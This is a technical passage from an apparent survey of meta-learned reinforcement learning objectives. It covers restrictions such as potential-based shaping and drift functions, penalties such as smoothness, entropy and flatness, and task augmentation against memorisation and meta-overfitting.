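The objective can also be a short formula instead of a network. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* searched for losses of this kind. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) describes the search language, in which a program combines the agent's experience, its networks and a few constants through operations such as addition and taking a maximum. In one search, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports, the best losses all had the form

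$$L = \delta^2 + k\,Q(s,a), \qquad \delta = Y - Q(s,a)$$

where *Q* is the agent's estimate of an action's value, *Y* is the target for that estimate, and *k* is a constant. The first term is DQN's usual loss. For a fixed target, the derivative with respect to *Q* is −2(*Y* − *Q*) + *k*, which is zero when *Q* = *Y* − *k*/2. The new loss therefore keeps estimates slightly below their targets. The paper reports good performance on environments outside the search.

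The formula also has a possible weakness. *k* is in the same units as the reward, so the same *k* has a hundred times the relative effect in a task whose rewards are a hundred times smaller. Even a one-line objective can therefore contain an assumption about its training tasks.

Lu and colleagues group this work with Alet and colleagues' symbolic search for curiosity algorithms (2020). They note that these methods improved results on simple tasks but do not guarantee that the resulting algorithms are correct.

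### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does come with a guarantee. It adds the bonus γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the original reward, as one version of Ferreira and colleagues' reward networks did, and the outer loop learns only Φ. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

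because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero in all final states, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the agent can't change it. (In an endless task, the first term vanishes if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1.) Starting the same sum from any state *s* and action *a* gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. For example, an agent can't earn a net bonus by walking in circles. But if Φ is not zero in the final states, the agent may prefer to end the episode where Φ is high.

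An unchanged optimum does not mean that a limited learner will reach it. Suppose an agent in a corridor receives 1 for reaching a goal at the right-hand end, and γ is 0.9. The best possible return, *V*, is 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from the squares one, two and three moves from the goal. The agent stands two moves away and considers only its next reward:

| Φ | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left | The agent moves |
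|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0 | −0.17 | Right |
| −*V* | 0 | 0.17 | Left |

The proof covers both choices of Φ, but one leads this agent to the goal and the other leads it away. The same problem can arise in practice. Ferreira and colleagues' reward for Cliff Walking was potential-based but could still be dangerous for agents that explored more.

### Drift functions

LPO also has a guarantee, because it belongs to a family of algorithms defined in *Mirror Learning* (2022). An algorithm in this family moves from policy π_*k* to the policy π that maximises

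$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathfrak{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi\,|\,s)$$

The drift function 𝔇 is a penalty for changing the policy. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from a second component, the neighbourhood, which puts a hard limit on the change. A valid drift function satisfies two conditions:

1. It is never negative, and it is zero when the policy stays the same.
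2. Its gradient is also zero at that point.

Under these conditions, no update lowers the expected return, and the returns converge to the optimum. The first condition prevents updates from lowering the return. Keeping the old policy would score zero, so the policy that maximises the expression scores at least zero. Since the penalty is never negative, the new policy's average advantage can't be negative either.

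The second condition prevents the policy from getting stuck. Suppose shifting a small probability δ to a better action gains 0.5δ. A penalty of 10δ² is smaller than this gain whenever δ is below 0.05, so a small enough shift is always worthwhile. A penalty of 10δ would outweigh the gain for every δ, and the policy would never change.

LPO satisfies both conditions by design. All its inputs are zero when *r* = 1, and the network has no bias terms, so its output is zero there too. The last layer subtracts a tiny constant and replaces negative values with zero, which makes the function flat around that point. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the inputs are zero there because each contains a factor of 1 − *r* or log *r*. A designer could therefore multiply a new input, such as training progress, by the same factors and keep the guarantee.

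But the proof assumes each update finds the exact maximum, whereas real agents take a few gradient steps using estimated advantages. It also doesn't establish how quickly an agent will learn. Lu and colleagues learned a second drift function, LPO-Zero, from scratch on several environments. It did much worse than LPO, which started close to PPO's drift function and was trained on one environment. They suggest LPO-Zero may need much more training. The guarantee covers both functions, so it can't explain why LPO did better.

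Because LPO depends on only two numbers, Lu and colleagues could plot it and look for patterns. When an action seems bad, LPO reduces its probability only to a certain point, so the agent keeps trying it occasionally. When an action seems good, LPO raises its probability more and more slowly, and stops for extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. They turned these two patterns into a formula called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

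$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - 0.6\tanh(\log(r)A/0.6)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. DPO matched LPO's performance on the simulated robots. However, Lu and colleagues warn that their approach could overfit to details of the PPO code it builds on. Neither the guarantee nor the short formula prevents this kind of overfitting to the inner learner.

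### Networks, copies, formulas and code

The most direct comparison of restricted and unrestricted objectives is in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, which tested up to five versions of each learned algorithm:

- The original "black-box" network came from ordinary meta-training.
- A copy of the same size learned to reproduce the original's outputs on artificial inputs, a process called distillation.
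- A smaller copy did the same with layers half as wide.
- A symbolic formula, which a search program fitted to the original's outputs, replaced the network.
- A language model, o3-mini, wrote code. It started from a hand-designed algorithm and saw the score of each attempt.

For LPO, No Features and the basic version of OPEN, meta-training used either Ant or four MinAtar games. The final tests covered these five environments and five others, including a simulated humanoid and a survival game. The recurrent version of OPEN trained on MinAtar, and LPG moved from grid worlds to MinAtar. The table compares each version with the original network. "In" refers to the meta-training environments and "out" to the others:

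| Learned algorithm | Copied networks | Symbolic formula | Language-model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | In: similar. Out: often slightly better | Much like the copies | In: worst. Out: best |
| No Features (8 inputs) | Smaller copy can be worse | Poor; invalid results out after MinAtar | In and out: best |
| OPEN (20 inputs) | Same size: slightly better out after MinAtar. Smaller: can be worse | Failed | Failed |
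| OPEN, recurrent | Poor | Not tested | Out: better |
| LPG, recurrent | Out: better on average, but uncertain | Not tested | Not tested |

Part of the gain probably comes from distillation itself, which tends to smooth out irregularities. If the main benefit were having fewer parameters, the smaller copies should have transferred best. Copying LPG's large network helped at both sizes, but with the small optimizers, the smaller copy sometimes did worse. The paper recommends trying a same-size copy, since it requires no further experience from the environments.

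Short formulas did not transfer better in general either. The formulas for OPEN were almost constant because the search could not handle so many inputs. The paper concludes that symbolic distillation is unlikely to improve performance, contrary to earlier suggestions that formulas should generalise better.

The language model's code probably transferred well because it stayed close to Adam and PPO, which researchers had already tested on a wide range of tasks. Its optimizer for the recurrent version of OPEN was very similar to Adam, and its attempts to use more of the inputs did worse. For LPO on Ant, the selected code was a smoother version of PPO's penalty. In a conversation printed in the paper, this was the model's first working proposal, and it scored 0.975 compared with PPO's 0.970. The model's optimizers also had a learning rate tuned for each test environment.

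Readable code makes a learned objective easier to check. The formula printed for LPO after meta-training on Ant satisfies both drift conditions, but the one for MinAtar does not. At *A* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, the MinAtar formula returns about −0.06, so the agent gets a bonus for changing its policy. Replacing negative values with zero would make the formula satisfy the first condition but not the second.

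The language model's code for MinAtar is a valid drift function, but its penalty is zero whenever the advantage is negative. This removes PPO's limit on how quickly an agent can abandon an action that seems bad, whereas LPO's learned objective encouraged agents to keep trying such actions. Average return would not reveal either problem.

### Update rules and rewards written by newer models

Language models can also write complete update rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write and recombine rules over ten generations. They scored each rule by training agents on five environments with five seeds each. To encourage new ideas, they banned standard components such as critics that learn from their own later estimates.

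The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, train a policy using short plans made in a learned model of the environment. The table gives the average of each agent's best return in the five environments outside the search:

| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
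| Walker2d | 3163 | 4595 | 1604 | 1298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

CG-FPD beat PPO on two of these environments, lost on two and tied on one, the same record as on the training environments. DF-CWP-CP went from three wins and one loss in training to one win and three losses here. DF-CWP-CP therefore shows signs of overfitting and CG-FPD does not, although both rules were readable code from the same kind of search.

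Even these results somewhat favor the rules. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' internal constants after the search and reported the best result for each environment, so the five new environments were not strictly held out. The table also uses each agent's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show that agents often reached a high return and then lost it. The rules also show that requiring readable code need not be a tight restriction, since a program can contain an entire planning system.

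In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the reward and the code that determines what the agent observes. The search tried 30 candidates per task with three seeds each. With ten new seeds, the winner's success rate fell from 67% to 45% on a robot-arm task and from 55% to 48% on a task where a four-legged robot must withstand pushes. At least part of this drop comes from the selection effect described earlier.

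They then changed the tasks and trained new agents with the same code. Doubling the force of the pushes reduced success from 50% to 18%, and more frequent pushes reduced it to 10%. For the robot arm, a faster target reduced success from 54% to 45%, and a wider target path reduced it to 30%. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and there was no hand-designed reward for comparison, so overfitting may not explain all of these drops.

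The code showed why one reward worked better than another. An early reward for the four-legged robot gave credit for staying in position only when the robot was upright. A later version removed this condition, so the robot could also learn from partial recoveries, and success rose from 32% to 55% during the search. Many of the rewards used potential-based shaping but also included bonuses for milestones and penalties for jerky movement, which the shaping proof doesn't cover.

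Overall, there is good evidence that readable objectives are easier to inspect, but little that readability itself makes them generalise better.

### What a restriction can rule out

A restriction can exclude the objective that would have worked best. Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, but some limited agents need a reward that changes it, such as Sorg's penalty for fish when the agent's lifetime is short. Zheng and colleagues' reward for visiting new places depends on where the agent has already been, so a function of the current location alone can't express it.

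Jaswal and colleagues found that the same restriction can be harmful on one task and useful on another. They compared the full search with one that could change only the reward:

| Task | Reward only | Reward and observations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, medium | 19% | 99% |
| Grid world, hard | 1% | 85% |
| Robot arm | 70% | 45% |

In the grid worlds, the original observations did not clearly show how objects related to each other, and no reward could make up for that. The robot arm's original observations were already adequate. Jaswal and colleagues suggest that the full search did worse on the arm because it produced overly complex observations.

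The choice of inputs should therefore depend on what meta-training can vary. The objective can learn to use training progress properly if progress will matter in use and meta-training includes many horizons. If an input hardly changes during meta-training, like small_fc's step number, leaving it out is safer. When the choice is unclear, the designer can meta-train with and without the input and compare the two objectives on validation tasks.

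## Penalising sharp, overconfident or memorised objectives

A restriction makes some objectives impossible. A penalty still allows them but lowers their score, so the outer loop keeps a suspicious feature only if it earns more than it costs:

$$\max_\eta \; \hat{J}(\eta) - \lambda P(\eta)$$

Here Ĵ is again the average score in meta-training, *P* measures the property the designer distrusts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

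A penalty can remove the bonus for moving left even when the bonus does no harm on other tasks. Varied tasks alone would leave it in place, because it still adds *b*/*n* to the average. If the bonus adds *p* to the penalty term, the outer loop drops it once λ*p* exceeds *b*/*n*. A useful feature with the same *p* that gains *g* points on every task stays as long as λ*p* is below *g*. With *b* = 10 and *g* = 2, λ*p* must be between 1 and 2 for ten tasks and between 0.1 and 2 for a hundred, so more tasks make the penalty easier to set. But if every training task has the same peculiarity, like the single goal in Empty Rooms, relying on it gains as much as a useful feature would, and no value of λ removes one while keeping the other.

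### What a penalty can act on

A penalty can apply to the objective's outputs, its sensitivity to its inputs, its parameters, or the behaviour of the learner it trains:

| Target | *P* | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (L2 penalty) | $\mathbb{E}[f_\eta(x)^2]$ | Large rewards or updates |
| Sensitivity (gradient penalty) | $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, \Vert\nabla_x f_\eta(x)\Vert - L)^2]$ | Rewards that jump between similar situations |
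| Parameters (weight decay) | $\Vert\eta\Vert^2$ | Large weights |
| The learner (entropy bonus) | $-\mathbb{E}[H(\pi_\theta)]$ | Learners that almost always choose the same action |

The entropy *H*(π) = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*) measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Spectral normalisation limits sensitivity by changing the network instead of the score. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. If the activation functions don't stretch their inputs either, the output changes by no more than the input does.

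These penalties are not interchangeable. A penalty on output size would penalise a reward of 10 in every state, but a penalty on sensitivity would not. A network that multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂ computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but the weight-decay term is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. An entropy bonus does nothing about a spike in the reward that no agent has found yet.

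The outer loop can also lower some penalties without changing how learners behave. Dividing a reward by ten cuts its squared outputs a hundredfold and its sensitivity tenfold, but an inner learner that rescales its rewards will train much as before. The designer should therefore fix the reward's scale first, for example by giving it a standard deviation of 1 over the training states.

### What smoothness buys

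Suppose a learned reward *R* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between states, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Take a state *s* that never occurred in meta-training, at distance *d* from the nearest state that did, *s*_near. Then

$$R(s) \le R(s_{\text{near}}) + L\,d$$

With *L* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the reward at *s* can exceed the reward at its nearest training state by at most 0.1 per step. But an agent that stays at *s* for 100 steps can collect 10 extra points, which is more than a task reward of 1. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward can reach 6.3. With *L* = 50, the same agent could collect 1,000 extra points. The penalty therefore makes the exploit a hundred times smaller, but the agent still does better by using it.

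To prevent the exploit over *T* steps, *LdT* must be smaller than the reward the agent gives up. For 100 steps and a task reward of 1, *L* must be below 0.05 at the same distance. States one unit apart could then differ by at most 0.05 in reward, which may be too little to guide a learner. Some correct rewards also have to be sharp, such as the one in Cliff Walking, which drops from −1 to −100 between neighbouring squares.

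The extra reward grows with time because the agent collects it at every step. Potential-based shaping avoids this because only the values of Φ at the start and the end affect the total. If Φ rather than the reward satisfies *L* = 0.5, an overestimate of 0.1 in the agent's last state adds at most 0.1 to its total, however long the agent stays there. Smoothness therefore protects much better when combined with potential-based shaping.

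The bound is also less useful if the nearest training state's own reward is too high, or if distance does not reflect the differences that matter. For example, an image of a robot hand holding a cup can differ by only a few pixels from one of a hand just touching it. A gradient penalty checks the slope only at sampled inputs, so the reward may be steeper between them. Spectral normalisation covers all inputs, but its bound multiplies the maximum slopes of all the layers, so it may flatten the reward more than necessary.

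An agent learns from long-run values as well as single rewards, and small differences in reward can add up there. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive limits on how sharply values can change when the reward, the environment and the policy are all smooth. In a simplified version, suppose each step stretches the distance between two trajectories by a factor *C*. If they start a distance *d* apart, their returns differ by at most

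$$L\,d \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\gamma C)^t$$

With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the sum is about 63 if *C* = 1 and about 1,190 if *C* = 1.05. A small instability in the environment can therefore undo much of the benefit of a smooth reward. Blondé and colleagues warn that differences in value can explode if the reward's variations are not limited, an effect they call compounding variations.

### Smooth rewards learned from demonstrations

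The best evidence for smoothness penalties on a reward comes from adversarial imitation learning, where an agent has to copy an expert without a reward from the environment. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from recordings of the expert. The agent's reward rises as its behaviour becomes more like the expert's.

The discriminator can overfit by separating the expert's behaviour from the agent's too easily. One common reward is −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the probability the discriminator assigns to the behaviour being the expert's. If *D* is almost 0 for everything the agent does early in training, the reward is also almost 0 and gives the agent little to learn from. A smooth discriminator's output can't drop from 1 to 0 over a short distance, so actions close to the expert's still get a higher reward than those further away.

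Blondé and colleagues compared several simple ways of regularising the discriminator. A gradient penalty did best, and the version with no limit on the discriminator's sensitivity did worst. They conclude that, on affordable hardware, the method needs such a limit to learn at all. They also found that how consistently the reward satisfied the limit strongly predicted how well the agent imitated the expert.

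A later study that trained more than 500,000 agents partly qualifies this conclusion. According to Blondé and colleagues, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation were always among the study's best methods, but weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training) and mixup (which trains on blends of examples) could match them. They argue that these three ordinary techniques encourage smoothness indirectly. With a dropout rate of *r*, for example, the limit on how much each layer can stretch its input is multiplied by 1 − *r*, so a rate of 0.5 in three layers would reduce the limit for the whole network to an eighth.

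Another option is the variational discriminator bottleneck, which limits how much information about each input reaches the discriminator's decision. The discriminator receives a noisy code *z* instead of the input *x*, and training enforces

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] \le I_{\max}$$

where *q*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution of codes for that input and *p*(*z*) is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on it. The penalty's weight rises when the codes carry too much information and falls when they carry less than the limit. Blondé and colleagues mention this kind of bottleneck as one remedy for overfitting, but they prefer the gradient penalty among the simplest techniques because of its balance between performance and cost.

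Unlike a frozen meta-learned objective, these rewards can be corrected during training because the discriminator keeps learning alongside the agent. If the agent finds a state where the reward is too high, its visits become new examples of non-expert behaviour, and the reward there should fall. The results show that smoothness helps an agent learn from a changing reward, but they don't test whether a smooth reward transfers better to new tasks or learners.

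### Entropy and L2 penalties on an update rule

Oh and colleagues used penalties directly in the outer loop when they meta-trained LPG. The gradient that changes the rule's parameters η is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta_N}(a|s) + \nabla_\eta B\big], \qquad B = \beta_0 H(\pi_{\theta_N}) - \beta_2\,\hat{\pi}^2 + \beta_1 H(y_{\theta_N}) - \beta_3\,\Vert\hat{y}\Vert^2$$

*G* is the trained agent's return, and *B* combines two entropy bonuses and two L2 penalties, with weights β₀ to β₃. The two entropy terms favor rules that produce agents with less certain policies and predictions. The L2 terms keep the rule's two outputs small so that its updates are not too aggressive. All four terms apply only in the outer loop, and new agents train with the finished rule without them.

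The weights were small, at 0.01 or 0.02 for the policy's entropy and 0.001 for the others. For an agent with two actions, going from 99% certainty to an even split raises the entropy from 0.06 to 0.69. At a weight of 0.01, this is worth only about 0.006 points of return. A bonus this small would not stop the outer loop from choosing a confident policy that has a clearly higher return, but it can matter early in meta-training, when a random rule often produces agents that always choose the same action and stop learning. Oh and colleagues also restarted an agent's lifetime whenever its policy became fully deterministic.

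In Oh and colleagues' test without penalties, LPG was unstable both when they removed the entropy term for the predictions and when they removed the two L2 terms together. They did not remove the policy's entropy term. A version of the rule that used an ordinary value function, instead of learning what to predict, was stable without the penalties but ended up performing worse. This suggests that LPG needs the penalties mainly because it has to learn what the agent should predict while also learning how to use the predictions.

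However, the test measured returns only on the 15 environments used in meta-training, so it shows that the penalties stabilise the search but not that they reduce overfitting. Oh and colleagues did improve generalisation in a preliminary experiment, but by restricting the information available to the rule rather than through a penalty. They cleared the rule's memory at the end of each episode, which made it harder for the rule to exploit patterns in a particular environment.

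It is unclear whether penalties matter as much for DiscoRL, the larger successor to LPG. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe on the project's web page, *disco rl*, how the outer loop improves the agents' performance, but they mention no penalties.

Results about entropy from other kinds of reinforcement learning may not carry over either. The review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) explains that the role of entropy depends on the setting. In ordinary reinforcement learning it encourages exploration, while in imitation learning it helps choose between behaviours that fit the demonstrations equally well. In LPG's outer loop it affects which rule is selected, and too strong a bonus could favour rules that leave agents undecided between actions at the end of training.

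### Flatness penalties in learned optimisation

A model's loss is flat around a solution if small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½*hx*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum and *h* is the curvature, and that the minima for the training data and new data are 0.1 apart. A model at the training minimum then has a loss of 0.5 on new data if *h* = 100, but only 0.005 if *h* = 1.

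Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, used this idea to train learned optimizers. Their first outer objective penalises the largest curvature where the inner learner ends up:

$$\min_\eta \; \hat{L}(\theta_H(\eta)) + \lambda\,\|\nabla^2_\theta \hat{L}(\theta_H(\eta))\|$$

The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is too expensive to penalise directly, so they tested three approximations. Their second objective replaces the curvature with the local entropy

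$$G(\theta;\gamma) = \log \int \exp\!\big(-\hat{L}(\theta') - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\big)\,d\theta'$$

which is high when the parameters around θ also have a low loss. Here γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from θ. The outer loop subtracts λ*G* from the loss. In the one-dimensional example, with γ = 1, *G* at the minimum is about 0.57 for *h* = 1 and −1.39 for *h* = 100, so maximising it favors the flatter solution. Yang and colleagues prove a general link between high local entropy and low curvature, but for convex losses, which neural networks usually don't have.

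The optimizer never receives the flatness penalty as an input. It has to learn to make updates that lead to flat solutions, and then use what it learned to train new models on an ordinary loss. Yang and colleagues report that both penalties substantially improved the test performance of models trained by several learned optimizers. They recommend the Hessian penalty for small networks, because it takes less time to compute, and local entropy for large ones.

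But these results concern a different kind of overfitting. Yang and colleagues distinguish between how well an optimizer reduces the training loss of new models and how well those models then perform on unseen data, and their penalties are meant to improve the second. A learned optimizer could lead every model to a flat solution on image tasks and still fail to train a language model. In their theory, the benefit on a new task also depends on how similar it is to the meta-training tasks.

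Low curvature is not a reliable sign of a better function either. If the two-weight network above has the loss ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², then (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minima and compute the same function, but their largest curvatures are 2 and 100.01. Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed theoretically that sharp minima can also generalise well, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge this work.

For meta-overfitting, it would make more sense to look for flatness in η, so that small changes to the objective barely affect how well it trains learners. Evolution strategies already do this to some extent, because they score random variations around η. An objective whose neighbours all do badly gets a poor average even if its own score is high. Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether flatness in η improves transfer, because they measure flatness in the inner learner's parameters.

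### Memorising tasks instead of learning from them

An objective can also fail because it stores answers to the training tasks. Rajendran and colleagues study this in methods that learn a new task from a few labelled examples and then answer test questions about it. They distinguish two failures:

- In memorisation overfitting, the model answers the test questions without using the new task's examples, because the answers to the training tasks are already stored in its parameters.
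- In learner overfitting, the model does use the examples, but its way of learning from them works only on the training tasks.

Memorisation is possible when a single model can solve all the training tasks at once. If dogs are always class 0 and cats always class 1, the model can store these labels. If half the tasks swap the labels, no fixed labelling is right for every task, so the model has to use each task's examples. Rajendran and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive.

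Measuring accuracy on the training tasks before and after the model adapts can distinguish the two failures. High accuracy before adaptation indicates memorisation, while a large improvement that doesn't carry over to new tasks indicates learner overfitting. Rajendran and colleagues observed both failures in the same experiment, and only the random seed determined which occurred.

They then changed how much the labels varied during meta-training. In the first version, each group of classes kept the same labels throughout. The second shuffled the labels within each group, and the third also drew new groups of classes for every task. The table gives accuracy on new tasks with one example per class:

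| Dataset and method | Fixed labels | Labels shuffled | Labels and groups shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs), MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Prototypical Networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Matching Networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw (is a robot's object the right way round?), MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

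On Mini-ImageNet, where guessing would give 20%, MAML gained 15.8 points, 12.5 of them from shuffling the labels alone. Preventing memorisation therefore helped more than adding new combinations of classes. The other two methods tested on Mini-ImageNet compare images with their nearest examples, so the order of the labels does not affect them, but they still benefited from the new combinations. On Omniglot, the fixed labels did little harm because there was enough training data.

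A learned objective that trains new learners from random parameters can't store answers in their starting weights, as MAML can, but it can still memorise answers if its inputs identify the task. For example, a reward that receives the agent's position could learn to favour one fixed corner, regardless of what the task rewards. LPG and the learned loss of Bechtle and colleagues can't do this directly, because neither receives the learner's inputs. A good test for memorisation is to swap the good and bad objects in a known world, as Kirsch and colleagues did with hearts and traps. If learners still go for the object that used to be good, the objective has memorised the answer.

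### Making the task's feedback necessary

Shuffling labels is an example of meta-augmentation, which creates new tasks by changing the correct answers while leaving the inputs the same. When the answers are numbers, Rajendran and colleagues add the same random offset ε to a task's examples and its test questions. If *X* is an input, *Y* its original answer and *Y′* the shifted one, and if it is possible to recover ε and *Y* from *X* and *Y′*, then

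$$H(Y'|X) = H(Y|X) + H(\varepsilon)$$

The uncertainty about the answer therefore grows by exactly the uncertainty in ε. With four equally likely offsets, the model has to get at least two bits of information from the examples, because they are its only source for the offset.

They tested this on images of objects, where the model has to predict how far each object is turned. Every object has its own zero position, which the model can work out only from the examples. Lower errors are better:

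| MAML version | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| Without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |

Removing weight decay cut the error by 31%, and adding augmentation then cut it by another 37%. The first figure comes from earlier work, while the rest are Rajendran and colleagues' own results from five runs each. They found that the weight decay had been so strong that the model couldn't fit even the training tasks. Augmentation can also cause underfitting. MAML underfit when the offsets came from a continuous range, so they used 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 instead.

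Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that a constant offset teaches the model very little, since it can correct for the offset by changing a single bias. They argue that augmentation should meet two conditions: it should make predictions depend more on the task's examples, and it should add new information to the outer loop. Their method MetaMix blends an example (*x_s*, *y_s*) with a test question (*x_q*, *y_q*):

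$$x_{\text{mix}} = \kappa x_s + (1-\kappa)x_q, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \kappa y_s + (1-\kappa)y_q$$

where κ is a random number between 0 and 1. It can also blend the network's internal representations instead of the raw inputs. For classification, they add Channel Shuffle, which replaces part of one class's representation with the corresponding part of another's. Yao and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods on many datasets, but for learned starting parameters only.

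Meta-augmentation can apply to any learned objective because it changes the tasks, not the objective. With a learned loss for classification, shuffling labels works as before. With rewards, the feedback and the designer's measure have to change together, and some changes alter the task in unintended ways. Multiplying all rewards by 2 doesn't change the best policy, but adding 0.1 per step to a maze whose only reward is 1 for reaching the exit can make wandering for 100 steps better than leaving. Swapping which objects are good is safer and directly prevents a reward from memorising one of them. Blending is harder to use because the average of two game states may not be a possible state.

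### Limiting stored information directly

Instead of changing the tasks, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, limited how much the shared parameters can store. As Rajendran and colleagues describe it, the method draws these parameters from a distribution *q* instead of using fixed values, and penalises *q* for moving away from a simple distribution *p*:

$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\text{loss after adaptation}\big] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

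Suppose *p* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A parameter that keeps this distribution incurs no penalty. Narrowing its standard deviation to 0.01 adds a penalty of about 4.1 nats, or 5.9 bits. Storing answers precisely in many parameters therefore incurs a large penalty, whereas using information from the task's own examples incurs none, because that information enters during adaptation.

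The evidence on combining the information penalty with augmentation is mixed. In a grid search, Rajendran and colleagues found that the two had complementary benefits for one type of model. For the MAML-based version, the best result came from augmentation with β = 0, which removes the penalty but still draws the parameters at random.

The same penalty could apply to η in a learned objective, but it discourages storing any information, including general rules that help on every task. The penalty has a clear purpose for a learned initialisation because new tasks supply the missing information through their examples, whereas a learned objective has to store general knowledge about how to learn in η, since new learners start with none.

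*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) uses a different penalty, which makes the outer loop increase the distance between the parameters the model reaches after adapting to different tasks. If the model had memorised everything, it would hardly change during adaptation, so these parameters would be almost identical. The researchers report an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot with fixed labels, both for MAML and for a model with an external memory.

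This penalty can also be exploited. In the simplest version for the memory-based model, the outer loop maximises the distance between internal summaries of the tasks, so doubling the size of every summary doubles the bonus without adding information. A later version instead uses a fixed target ratio between the summaries' distance and the tasks' distance, which removes the incentive to enlarge the summaries without limit. However, Pan and colleagues searched for the ratio that gave the highest test accuracy, so the test tasks were not strictly held out for that version.

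The distance penalty has no obvious use for learned objectives. Fresh learners already end up with different parameters when their tasks or random seeds differ, so a large distance doesn't show that they used their tasks' feedback.

### Noise in the outer gradients

Noise can also go into the training process rather than the tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* describes an earlier method, DropGrad, as randomly dropping parts of the outer gradients, so that the shared parameters can't fit the training tasks too closely. The paper's own method, MGAug, produces varied gradients by removing parts of the inner learner:

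1. The learner adapts to a task as usual, and the outer loop computes its gradient.
2. MGAug removes some of the learner's starting parameters, and the smaller learner adapts to the same task again.
3. The outer loop computes another gradient from this smaller learner.
4. After several rounds with different amounts removed, the outer loop updates the shared parameters with all the gradients.

The parameters to remove can be chosen at random. Catfish pruning is more targeted. It first estimates how much the loss on the task's test questions would change without each parameter, then removes those that seem to store the most memorised information. The smaller learner then has to relearn from the examples what it can no longer recall. The paper reports significant improvements for several methods that learn starting parameters or image features. It also reports that shuffling labels reduces memorisation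 only briefly during training, which suggests that shuffling alone may not be enough.

MGAug's method of breaking memories doesn't carry over to a learned objective whose learners start from random parameters, since those parameters hold no memories. But removing random parts of each learner's network would still vary the inner learners' architectures with little compute, which might reduce overfitting to one architecture. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient for η is also possible, but the results for learned starting parameters don't show whether it would help.

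### Choosing the strength of a penalty

A penalty has no effect if it is too weak, and if it is too strong it prevents learning, as weight decay did in the pose experiment. Yao and colleagues note that weight decay is a particular problem for learned starting parameters because it limits how far the model can adapt. Pan and colleagues note that neither L2 penalties nor dropout prevents memorisation of tasks, because both work on the data within a task.

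The designer can try several values of the penalty weight λ, including zero, with several meta-training seeds each, and use validation tasks to choose between them. The training-task scores should come from the same runs. If a penalty raises the training and validation scores by the same amount, it has probably made meta-training more stable rather than reduced overfitting. If it lowers the training score but raises the validation score, it has more likely reduced overfitting.

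For LPG, this comparison is hard because meta-training often fails without the penalties. One solution would be to keep them on until the rule works reliably, then gradually reduce them to zero in half of the runs. If rules from both halves did equally well on Atari, the penalties would have been useful only for getting meta-training started.

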